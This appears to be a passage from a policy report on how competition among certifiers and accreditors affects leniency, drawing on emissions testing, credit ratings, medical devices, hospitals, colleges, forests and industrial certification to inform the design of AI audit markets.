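New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state sets the price of a test, which was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want their cars to pass, and can take a car that fails to another garage.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests by 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the garage's broad area. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, this is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The first rival had about three times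 the average effect, and the predicted pass rate kept rising up to the sixth rival.

A failed test made an owner 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The test fee is only a small part of the lost business. Service and repairs on one common model cost its owner an estimated $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of what they charge for such work as gross profit. A lenient garage thus profits from repair work, much as a lenient AI auditor could profit from consulting contracts.

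Bennett and colleagues then compared groups of cars and garages where competition should matter more or less. The figures below combine their published estimates.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
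| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 |

The best evidence of cheating is that the pass rate rose with competition only for older cars, which were easier to cheat on. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults just before the test, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from before 2001 and only one on later cars, so erasing the faults worked more often on older cars. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, which may be why competition had no clear effect on those cars' results.

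New garages responded most strongly to competition, but they were not more lenient overall. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was 0.96 percentage points below that of an established one. A new garage would have needed more than four rivals for its pass rate to exceed the established garage's, and the average number of rivals was 1.6.

The last row of the table shows that fleet garages, such as those run by police departments and universities, had lower pass rates where there were more garages nearby. This is harder to explain, because fleet garages don't compete for customers, so the number of nearby garages should not affect their pass rates. The result supports the view that crowding alone does not produce leniency, but it also suggests that areas with many garages differ in ways that the controls missed. Bennett and colleagues warn that their results are not definitively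 causal, because garages choose where to open.

They estimate that if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles, about 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years, an increase of only about 2 percent in recorded failures. This estimate is probably too low, because drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles, so even the garages with no close rival faced some competition. Studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed were passed fraudulently. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but local competition may account for only a small part of the leniency.

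New York also actively supervised its garages. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Neither these checks nor the fixed price eliminated the link between competition and leniency. Paying AI evaluators a standard fee from a pool would therefore probably not be enough to prevent leniency if developers could still choose their evaluators.

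### Who pays and who wants accuracy

Competition has improved accuracy in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk that found positive effects among equity analysts, who advise investors on company shares. Investors pay for this advice indirectly, so an analyst with a poor record can lose their support. Bond issuers, however, pay for their own ratings and may leave a rating agency that has a strict record.

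Equity analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out which predictions were wrong. An agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the final repayment is due. Because the two markets differ both in who pays and in how quickly investors discover errors, comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

A 2008 draft by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips also found a benefit from competition. The quality of the information in insurers' ratings improved when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, previously the only agency rating insurers. This result depends on a model of what each insurer's rating should have been, so it could be wrong if the model is. It also concerns the arrival of a second agency, which may do more good than the arrival of a third.

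The insurance result suggests that competition can help even when certifiers charge the companies they assess, as rating agencies usually do. A strict new agency could have this effect because strong insurers have good reason to pay for a rating that sets them apart from weaker ones.

This works only if the client needs to persuade someone who wants an accurate answer. Insurance customers want one because they may lose money if an insurer fails. A New York driver has to persuade only the state, which accepts a pass from any licensed garage, and the neighbours who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice of garage. AI certification involves both situations. A hospital buying a diagnostic system wants to know whether it works, so a strict certifier could win business by proving that it does. Customers have much less reason to pay to protect outsiders, so competition could improve certificates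 of reliability while weakening those that cover risks such as biological weapons.

Making users pay would bring auditors' incentives closer to those of equity analysts, but it is hard to arrange. Rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. An AI certificate is also easy to copy, and the auditor would still need access from the developer. Users can also be biased. An investor who already owns a bond may prefer that nobody downgrades it, and a company that has built its business on one AI model may not want an audit to criticize that model.

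### Why the same tests would be hard to run on AI

Researchers could measure small effects in New York because they had millions of similar tests. If they compared 100 AI audits from a market with few auditors with 100 from a market with many, and the underlying pass rate was 93 percent in both, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points. That is nearly 80 times the effect of an extra garage. There are far fewer than 200 developers of the most advanced models, and their systems differ much more than two cars of the same make and age.

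Bond researchers can also use defaults as a public and fairly clear measure of whether a rating was wrong. AI audits have no such measure, and even when a system visibly fails, it may be unclear whether a competent auditor should have foreseen the failure. Pass rates would be easier to collect, but researchers would need to know a good deal about the systems to tell lenient auditors from auditors with better clients.

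## Sectors with several accreditors: medical devices, hospitals, colleges and forests

Credit ratings and emissions tests show how competing certifiers behave under official rules. Medical devices, hospitals, colleges and forests have had rival bodies that approve certifiers, or rivals that wrote their own standards, and some of these sectors have decades of history. In each, it matters how many bodies could grant approval, who could choose among them, what happened to standards and what corrected the failures.

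European governments act as accreditors when they designate notified bodies. The private accreditors of American hospitals and colleges are more like AI certifiers, and the federal agencies that approve them have the role that ANAB has for AI.

### Medical devices in the European Union

Under directives from the 1990s, medical devices could be sold in the European Union without a public authority's approval. The maker of a medium- or high-risk device instead hired a notified body, whose certificate allowed the device to be sold in every member state. The European Commission (2012) counted around 80 notified bodies when it proposed a stricter law. The member state that designated a body also supervised it, but manufacturers could hire any body and so could choose which government supervised their certifier.

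Governments had a weak incentive to be strict. A state that designated a lax notified body kept the jobs and the fees, while most of the patients at risk lived in other countries. Outsiders could not easily tell whether any state chose lax bodies for this reason until a scandal forced the authorities to examine one another's work.

The scandal concerned Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. EU Monitor gives estimates of 40,000 women with PIP implants in the United Kingdom, 30,000 in France and 18,500 in Spain. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, issued the company's certificates. The Commission had already moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003.

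The PIP case is good evidence that announced audits are weak against deception. The French manufacturer knew when auditors from its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, were coming, and hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The case is poor evidence about competition between certifiers. Although PIP used a certifier from another country, the known facts don't show that it had shopped around for a lenient one, and a single European certifier that announced its visits could have missed the same fraud.

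It did lead to a direct check on the designating authorities. Member states and the Commission agreed on an emergency plan in 2012, and voluntary joint assessments began in January 2013, according to Maxwell's *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies*. Experts from the Commission and other member states examined a notified body alongside its national authority. The European Commission acknowledges that these visits identified problems, and their results helped it implement compulsory joint assessments under Regulation 920/2013.

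The regulation, which Eurlexa reproduces, left the final decision with the national authority, but an authority that rejected the joint team's recommendations had to give its reasons within two weeks of its decision. Designations expired after at most five years, and renewal required repeating the procedure. The joint team had little formal power. Its main effect was to let foreign experts see the evidence, so that a government could no longer approve a weak body without other governments knowing.

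The number of notified bodies then fell. Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) reported a drop in one year from 73 to 63 under the main devices directive, and from 26 to 23 for diagnostic tests. Joint assessments may have driven out weak bodies, but competent small ones may also have left because the work had become too expensive. The bodies' association, Team-NB, also lost members, notably after it made them sign a code of conduct. A body that disliked the code could leave the association and continue certifying.

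A 2017 regulation went further and made every notified body apply again under stricter criteria. Only about 20 had qualified when it took effect in May 2021, and the number recovered to about 50 by 2025. In Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2021* (2022), five of the 26 bodies that answered were still waiting for designation. Manufacturers added to the delay by submitting incomplete files. Of the 21 bodies that checked files for completeness before reviewing them, 16 found that at least half were incomplete.

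The EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Certificates from the old system therefore stayed valid for several years, partly because the new system had too few notified bodies to issue replacements. The shortage worried officials enough that Gesundheit Österreich's *Study supporting the monitoring of availability of medical devices* (2025) surveyed notified bodies every two months. Governments now designating notified bodies under the AI Act face the same choice between applying strict standards from the start and having enough bodies ready on time.

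### Hospitals in the United States

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions to receive payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor to do so. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, approves the accreditors and treats the hospitals they accredit as meeting its conditions.

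The Joint Commission dominated hospital accreditation for decades. Health Inequality Lab's *Joint Commission Memo* (2022) traces its monopoly power partly to the 1965 law that created Medicare. Standards remained in question under the monopoly. The GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had too little power over a system that relied on the Joint Commission's assurances.

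By 2021 hospitals could choose among four accreditors. The figures below come from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). They cover the year to September 2021 and exclude psychiatric hospitals.

| Accreditor | Accredited hospitals | First surveys | Renewal surveys | Denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 2,922 | 35 | 878 | 4 |
| DNV | 392 | 42 | 125 | 13 |
| CIHQ | 115 | 14 | 54 | 4 |
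| ACHC | 80 | 2 | 36 | 0 |

DNV, part of the Norwegian group that also certifies AI management systems, accredited less than a seventh as many hospitals as the Joint Commission but carried out more first surveys. First surveys include those of hospitals that have moved from another accreditor, so the accreditors were probably competing in part for hospitals that were already accredited.

The denials are an imperfect measure of strictness. An accreditor must deny a hospital if its first survey finds a serious deficiency, meaning a breach of an entire Medicare condition. If all the denials followed first surveys, DNV turned away 31 percent of its new applicants and the Joint Commission 11 percent. DNV may have been stricter or may have attracted weaker hospitals. CMS also found that accreditors sometimes recorded a serious deficiency as a minor one, which would make the number of denials too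 low.

#### The disparity rate

A better measure comes from CMS's validation surveys. State inspectors do their own full survey of a hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor found. CMS then compares the two reports to calculate the disparity rate, which is the share of these hospitals where the state found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed.

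Suppose the state rechecks 100 hospitals and finds serious deficiencies at 50, but the accreditor had reported them at only 10 of those 50. The accreditor missed serious deficiencies at 40 hospitals, or 80 percent of the hospitals that had them. The disparity rate is only 40 percent because it divides those 40 by all 100 hospitals rechecked.

NCHR, a health research and advocacy group, cited CMS rates of 46 percent for hospitals and 57 percent for psychiatric hospitals when it supported tighter rules for accreditors. These were the latest figures it had, and they must predate March 2020, when the pandemic led CMS to suspend validation surveys. CMS completed 119 hospital validation surveys in fiscal 2019, 45 in 2020 and none in 2021. HFM Magazine's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022* reported that the overall hospital rate had fallen by only 5 percent in the 2019 figures.

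A rate of 46 percent is worrying, but it doesn't prove accreditors are worse inspectors than the states. Suppose every hospital has three serious deficiencies, and each team independently notices each one half the time. At 58 percent of hospitals, the state will find at least one deficiency that the accreditor missed, even though the teams are equally good. A fair comparison would also count what the state missed. Some problems may also have appeared in the weeks between the two visits.

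Comparing accreditors is harder still. At the 2019 pace, CMS rechecked about 3 percent of accredited hospitals a year, which would give DNV about 12 validation surveys and ACHC two or three. With 12 surveys and a true rate of 46 percent, chance alone could easily produce a result anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. DNV has advertised that it had by far the lowest disparity rate in 2018. Its advantage may be real, but one year's figures are weak evidence of it. The advertisement is better evidence that a published measure of accuracy gives an accreditor something to compete on besides price and leniency.

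CMS also scored accreditors on less useful performance measures, such as whether they sent notification letters on time and kept their databases up to date. From 2017 to 2019, accreditors averaged between 85 and 99 percent on the measures that CMS retired in 2020, while validation surveys kept finding serious deficiencies that the accreditors had missed. CMS recognised in 2020 that the measures were administrative and did not assess the quality of accreditors' surveys.

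#### The 2026 rule on conflicts of interest

Hospital accreditors also sell advice. A hospital could pay its accreditor for a mock survey, a rehearsal of the inspection, shortly before the real one. CMS (2026) banned this in June 2026 for a hospital's first survey and for the 12 months before it renews its accreditation. Accreditation lasts up to three years, so an accreditor could still sell such help to a hospital during the first two. The ban prevents these sales at the worst time, but the accreditor may still not want to lose the hospital as a consulting client.

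In *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), CMS gave two further reasons for the rule. Some accreditors had told hospitals in advance when inspectors would come, against the agency's policy, and some hospitals had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027. Accreditors will then have to apply at least Medicare's own conditions, inspect without notice and exclude staff who have an interest in the hospital or whose close relatives do. An accreditor that performs badly will have to publish a plan to correct its work.

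Under the same rule, according to ASHE, the hospital engineers' society, CMS will phase out the repeat surveys that check accreditors' work and have state inspectors accompany accreditors instead. CMS tried this on 30 surveys in 2019. The change saves hospitals a second inspection and means that both teams see the same conditions. But accompanied surveys, like the witnessed audits of AI certifiers, are more likely to expose incompetence than leniency, which makes them a poor replacement in a market where hospitals choose and pay their accreditors.

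CMS has another weakness in its dealings with the Joint Commission. In 2020 it renewed the Joint Commission's approval for only two years, according to PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*. The short renewal was a real warning, but the threat of refusing approval altogether was never very believable, because refusal would have left more than four-fifths of accredited hospitals looking for a new accreditor or a state inspector at the same time.

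### Colleges in the United States

American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges whose accreditor the Department of Education recognises. Colleges pay dues to their accreditor. Until July 2020, seven regional accreditors each covered a group of states, so most public and non-profit colleges had little choice of accreditor. Rules that the Department issued in 2019 removed these boundaries from that date. Career colleges, many of them run for profit, already had a choice of national accreditors, and one of those accreditors failed more visibly than any other.

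#### The fall of ACICS

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) once accredited more than 230 colleges (Schwartz, 2022, *Feds yank ACICS’ recognition, add strict requirements on colleges it accredited*). They included two large for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, which later collapsed. Both kept their accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and dismal graduation rates, according to BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*.

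A senior official at the U.S. Department of Education ended ACICS's recognition in September 2016. The Department records that a federal court sent the case back to the Secretary of Education in March 2018, and the Department then restored recognition. Its staff found new failures in February 2021, an official withdrew recognition again that June, and the deputy secretary made the decision final in August 2022, almost six years after recognition was first withdrawn.

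The official grounds for the decision against ACICS were narrower than the public case. The U.S. Department of Education cited poor monitoring of colleges and inadequate administrative capability. Student Defense (2022), an advocacy group, said that ACICS had accredited a school that did not exist. ACICS (2022) called the decision "deeply flawed" and claimed to have substantially met any reasonable reading of the criteria. Still, career staff, an independent advisory committee and officials all found against ACICS in 2021 and 2022. This is good evidence that ACICS applied its standards weakly, but it does not show that competition with other accreditors was the cause, since a lone accreditor that depended on dues from the same colleges might have behaved no better.

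Derecognising an accreditor can heavily penalise people who weren't responsible for its failings. Cooley's *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS* (2016) said that the Secretary could let affected colleges keep their federal aid provisionally for at most 18 months while they looked for another accreditor. Students at a college that failed to find one could lose their grants and loans. By the final decision, ACICS had only 27 colleges with 3,800 students (Ferguson 2022), so ending its recognition did limited damage. Doing so in 2016 was much riskier because ACICS was larger then. A commission would face the same difficulty in revoking a licence under Ball's plan for AI.

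#### New accreditors and new rules

Federal policy has since turned towards more competition. President Trump signed an executive order on accreditation in April 2025, and that June six southern state university systems announced an accreditor of their own, the Commission for Public Higher Education. Universities that set up their own accreditor have an obvious interest in its rules, although established accreditors also depend on the colleges they judge. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Education's *Regulatory Guidance Relating to the Criteria and Process for Initial Recognition* lowered barriers for new accreditors, expressly to promote competition. The department also awarded nearly $15 million to support new accreditors and colleges seeking to gain accreditation or change accreditor.

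A broader rule followed on 30 October 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes its main changes to the market:

- A new accreditor no longer has to operate for two years before it applies for recognition. It needs standards, procedures and at least one applicant, and must have accredited at least one college or programme before it gains recognition.
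- A college can change accreditor without waiting for the Department's approval, but must show reasonable cause. Escaping enforcement does not count as one.
- A college that changes accreditor must say so on its website within 10 business days.
- The Secretary may not assign colleges to accreditors or favour one recognised accreditor over another.

The last provision rules out the central feature of the Gujarat experiment, in which factories had to accept an assigned auditor. The "reasonable cause" test is the main protection against colleges leaving an accreditor because it is strict, and it requires officials to work out a college's motives after it has moved. The two-year rule also gave officials a new accreditor's record to examine. Without that rule, they will have to judge a new accreditor largely by its written standards, which show only how strict it plans to be.

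The political argument over college accreditation has produced more claims than evidence. Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* quotes a statement by Under Secretary of Education Nicholas Kent that accreditors had acted as "a cartel to protect their interests". The Department also blames the old system for higher costs and for employers asking for needless degrees. Costs and degree requirements have many causes, and the cartel charge is hard to reconcile with colleges' freedom since 2020 to choose their accreditor.

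Critics predict harms that it is too early to observe. Turner, in *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges*, quotes Bob Shireman, an Obama administration official, who fears that the government will use accreditors to control which political views colleges present. The new rule requires accreditors to consider colleges' policies on intellectual diversity, but the Department replies that it does not force accreditors to adopt a particular standard. Third Way's *Negotiators Reach Consensus on Accreditation Reform* objected to an earlier draft of the rule for giving accreditors more duties without more resources. These arguments concern federal power and workload, and neither side has shown that standards rose or fell after the regional boundaries disappeared.

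Meanwhile, the Department has been harder on some existing accreditors. On 21 October 2026 it found three large accreditors of career colleges in breach of 21, 17 and 10 of its criteria, according to Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026). It barred the first two from accrediting new institutions for 12 months, putting roughly 300 applications to one of them on hold. Breaches can be serious or clerical, so the totals do not measure how far colleges' standards had slipped. The Department can use this penalty more readily than derecognition because existing students keep their aid. But the penalty also removes two competitors from the market for new clients while the Department is trying to increase competition.

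### Forests

Forest certification is closer to competition between standards. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. An American trade association for forest and paper companies started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) the following year. In 1999 European forest owners set up the body now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes, later including SFI.

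A forest owner can be certified under FSC, PEFC, both or neither. The choice also determines the accreditor, because FSC uses a single accreditor that it created, while PEFC's schemes use national accreditors such as ANAB. FSC and PEFC can therefore compete on what their standards require as well as on how strictly auditors apply them.

SFI began as a code on which member companies reported their own progress. Environmental campaigners compared it unfavourably with FSC, and over the next decade or so it became more like FSC. It introduced independent audits, a product label and a system for tracking wood from forest to shop, and gave environmental and social representatives seats on a board separate from the trade association. FSC had started with outside audits and with voting power divided among environmental, social and economic members. On these points the weaker scheme raised its standards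 by copying the stronger one.

SFI and FSC still differed on other rules. SFI let companies clear-cut areas averaging up to 120 acres, while FSC's American standard set much lower limits in some regions. FSC also put more weight on Indigenous peoples' consent to logging on their land. But FSC did relax its own rules somewhat by allowing its label on products that mix certified wood with wood from other controlled sources. This made it easier for paper mills to take part, but the label no longer meant that all the wood came from a certified forest.

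The pattern suggests that rules converged most readily where improvements barely reduced the timber harvest. An independent audit is a modest expense for a large landowner, while a limit on clear-cut size restricts how it can harvest every year. For AI developers, a requirement to publish a safety policy would resemble the audit rule, and a requirement to delay a profitable model would resemble the clear-cut limit. If rival schemes converged on policies and audit procedures, that would be weak evidence that they agreed on when a model is too dangerous to release.

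Pressure from buyers is the most likely reason the standards rose. Campaigners pressed retailers to stock certified wood, and in 1999 Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, promised to prefer it. For many years, a leading green-building programme gave credit only for FSC wood. SFI's members therefore had a commercial reason to make their label more credible. This fits Lerner and Tirole's model, in which applicants accept stricter terms when users can tell one approval from another. But the campaigns, new laws and changes in forestry practice all came in the same period, so the timing alone cannot prove that competition between labels caused the improvement. Comparing the texts of the standards also does not show how carefully auditors applied them.

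### Comparing the histories

| Sector | Who approved the assessors | Who chose the assessor | What happened to standards | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | National authorities | The manufacturer, across all member states | Audits missed a long fraud; the role of competition is unclear | Joint assessments, then stricter designation |
| US hospitals | One federal agency | The hospital, which could also use state inspectors | Accreditors often missed deficiencies that states found | Back-checks, then limits on consulting |
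| US colleges | One federal department | The college, within a region until 2020 in most cases | ACICS applied its rules weakly; the effect of opening the regions is unknown | Withdrawal of recognition |
| Forests | FSC's own accreditor, or national accreditors for its rivals | The forest owner | Procedures converged upwards; some logging rules stayed apart | Pressure from campaigners and buyers |

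The number of accreditors does not predict the results well. Hospital inspections had problems both when the Joint Commission was nearly alone and after competitors entered, while the forest schemes improved some of their rules in open competition. The results seem to depend more on who compares the certificates. Large wood buyers and campaigners could tell the forest labels apart. Medicare pays a hospital the same whichever approved accreditor it uses, and federal student aid works in a similar way, so hospitals and colleges gain nothing from the government by choosing a stricter accreditor.

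Officials were also slow to act. The stricter device regulation began to apply eleven years after PIP's fraud was discovered. Regulators found it hardest to act against bodies that many clients depended on, such as the Joint Commission, ACICS in 2016 and the notified bodies that held thousands of old certificates. A government can close one of five accreditors more easily than the only one, which is an argument for having several that the theory of leniency tends to overlook. But the remaining accreditors need spare capacity to take on the closed one's clients, and Europe's notified bodies did not have it.

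These sectors are well known partly because something went wrong in them. Sectors where several accreditors worked quietly for decades attract fewer investigations, so famous cases tend to make competition look more dangerous than it is. There was also no otherwise similar sector with a single accreditor to compare each one against. Rules, public attention and the inspected organisations changed along with the number of accreditors, often in response to the same scandal.

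Evidence about individual clients would be more persuasive, especially on whether organisations leave an accreditor after it criticises them and then pass easily elsewhere. Such evidence may soon be available for American colleges, which must announce each change of accreditor from July 2027. Researchers could match those announcements with earlier sanctions and the new accreditor's decisions. No such record exists for AI developers, and neither of California's new laws on AI auditors would create one.

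## Comparisons of accredited and unaccredited organisations

Several studies have compared members of voluntary schemes with similar organisations that stayed out, but none covers AI developers. Most concern ordinary workplaces, where governments already record pollution, injuries and breaches of the law, so researchers can judge a company by those records instead of its certificate. Certificates were not assigned at random, so the researchers had to estimate how much of any difference existed before certification.

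### Chemical companies without inspectors

The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to take part and adopt six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each member assessed its own progress every year, no outsider had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

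King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from a government register and weighted each chemical by its danger, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

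Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they tended to be larger, better known and in more polluting parts of the industry. King and Lenox had expected heavy polluters to join for two reasons. A member can point to the programme after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when both belong.

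Dirty firms have more cheap improvements left to make, and in these data they tended to improve faster the following year. Members should therefore have been catching up with non-members, but they improved at almost exactly the same pace, and more slowly than equally dirty non-members. The shortfall was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' annual improvement.

A stricter test, which allowed for permanent differences between firms, also gave a negative estimate, but it could be due to chance. The test relied on the firms that joined or left after 1990, which were few because membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

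They blame the lack of sanctions and suggest that informed outsiders may need to impose them. They contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition between them, so sanctions may not explain all of the institute's success. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete hard.

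Responsible Care later became stricter. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports the industry's reply to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. The data cover only 1987 to 1996, so they cannot show whether the later changes worked for the chemical industry.

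### Factories with audited certificates

Companies that seek an ISO 14001 certificate for environmental management normally undergo an outside audit. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American factories regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 were certified by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each factory spent out of compliance with air pollution rules.

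Factories with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek certification. A factory that had been out of compliance for half of 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8 percent chance of joining, compared with about 1 percent for one that had always complied or never complied.

Potoski and Prakash accounted for selection in two steps. They first estimated each factory's chance of certification from its size, past compliance, inspections, emissions and surroundings. They then estimated its later compliance, adjusting for hidden traits that might affect both certification and compliance. By this method, certification reduced the share of time factories spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

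The published averages are much closer, at 11.4 percent of the time for certified factories and 12.5 percent for the others, a difference of four days a year. Even these figures are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4 percent as the average for all factories, which is impossible if the 96 percent that were uncertified averaged 12.5 percent.

Most of the estimated benefit therefore seems to come from the model's adjustments, which imply that certified factories would have had worse records than the rest without certification. That is plausible, because a factory in some trouble has a reason to seek help. But the model assumes that a factory's emissions affect its compliance only by changing its chance of being certified. This would be wrong if, for example, officials watched dirty factories more closely. Potoski and Prakash report that their results hold without this assumption, but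 the model then has to rely on an assumption about how the hidden traits are distributed, which is no easier to check.

Government officials also decide which factories are out of compliance, and the officials Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of ISO 14001. One said that very few regulators would give certified factories an automatic pass, but even a little goodwill toward those factories could account for a difference of a few days.

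The contrast with Responsible Care fits the view that outside audits make members do more, though Potoski and Prakash call this explanation a conjecture. The two studies also measured different outcomes, permit compliance and emissions, and a factory can obey its permit without reducing its emissions.

### Injuries before and after certification

Researchers have also studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that later became the basis for ISO 45001. It is a close parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 because it specifies which processes companies must have but not the results they must achieve. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) covers American workplaces, and *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) covers Danish ones. An earlier American study,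 *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), covers publicly listed manufacturers. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examines injuries in companies certified under ISO 9001, which concerns the quality of products and services.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | US workplaces, 1995–2016 | Changes in certified workplaces and similar uncertified ones | 20 percent fewer injuries and illnesses |
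| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 certified Danish workplaces and 12,297 others, 2010–2018 | Accident rates before and after certification, against matched workplaces | Severe accidents 14 percent lower two years before certification and 15 percent lower three years after |
| Lo and colleagues | 211 certified US manufacturers | Each firm's performance against what would be expected without certification | Better safety, productivity and profitability |
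| Levine and Toffel | Nearly 1,000 California companies | Companies that adopted ISO 9001 and matched companies that did not | Slightly lower injury rates, but no fall in total injury costs |

The American workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification were already safer than comparable ones. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore compared changes in injuries instead of levels, so their estimate of a 20 percent reduction excludes this initial difference.

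A customer looking for a safe supplier can use the whole difference in safety between certified and uncertified workplaces, whatever caused it. A government considering whether to make certification compulsory should count only the part of the difference that certification caused, because once every workplace must be certified, the certificate no longer identifies those that were safer to begin with.

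The prospect of certification may have made the Danish workplaces safer, even though the gap barely changed between two years before the certificate and three years after it. A company has to build its safety system before an auditor can approve it, and Dyreborg and colleagues accept that workplaces may have become safer during this preparation. Records from five or six years before certification could help to separate this effect from selection, in which safer companies are more likely to seek certification. The estimates are also imprecise. The figure for three years after certification could be anywhere from 3 to 25 percent, so the study could have missed a modest further improvement.

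Danish employers may have had less room to improve than American ones. Differences in what the studies counted probably do not explain their conflicting results. Viswanathan and colleagues counted all recorded injuries and illnesses, while the main Danish result concerns severe accidents, but Dyreborg and colleagues also found no decline in all reportable accidents after certification.

Lo and colleagues found larger gains in firms with complex and tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one part can spread quickly to others. This is encouraging for AI developers, whose systems are complex. But safety and profits rose together, which might also happen if a company had just hired better managers who improved both and sought a certificate at the same time.

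In Levine and Toffel's study, companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business, so the later comparison covers only survivors. If the uncertified companies that closed were also the most dangerous, their closure made the remaining uncertified companies look safer and hid part of the benefit of certification. But the certified companies may also have survived more often because they were healthier from the start, in ways that matching did not capture.

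*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compared 92 countries from 1993 to 2012 and found that 1 percent more ISO 9001 certificates was associated with 0.04 percent fewer injuries. At that rate, a country that doubled its certificates would have nearly 3 percent fewer injuries. The link was stronger where the law protected workers poorly, which suggests that private certificates may matter most where the state does little. However, national figures cannot show that the certified workplaces were the ones that became safer, and countries that gain certificates are often changing in many other ways.

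### Patients in accredited hospitals

Hospital researchers can measure deaths as well as compliance with standards. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported none, and no study concluded that accreditation did harm overall. These results are more favourable than those of the randomised trial in KwaZulu-Natal, where the independent measures of quality barely changed.

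Selection probably explains part of the contrast. The studies that found lower death rates covered only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish national programme. Several compared hospitals that followed the accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that followed them less closely. A hospital with enough experienced nurses is likely to do better on its accreditation survey and have a lower death rate, even if the survey changes nothing.

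*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a paper on heart-attack patients in South Korea, describes one of the more careful Danish studies. The Danish study adjusted for patients' characteristics and other illnesses and for differences between hospitals. It found that patients in the hospitals that complied best were less likely to die within 30 days but no less likely to need urgent readmission. Such adjustments remove much of the difference between patients but are less effective at removing differences in how well managers run a hospital.

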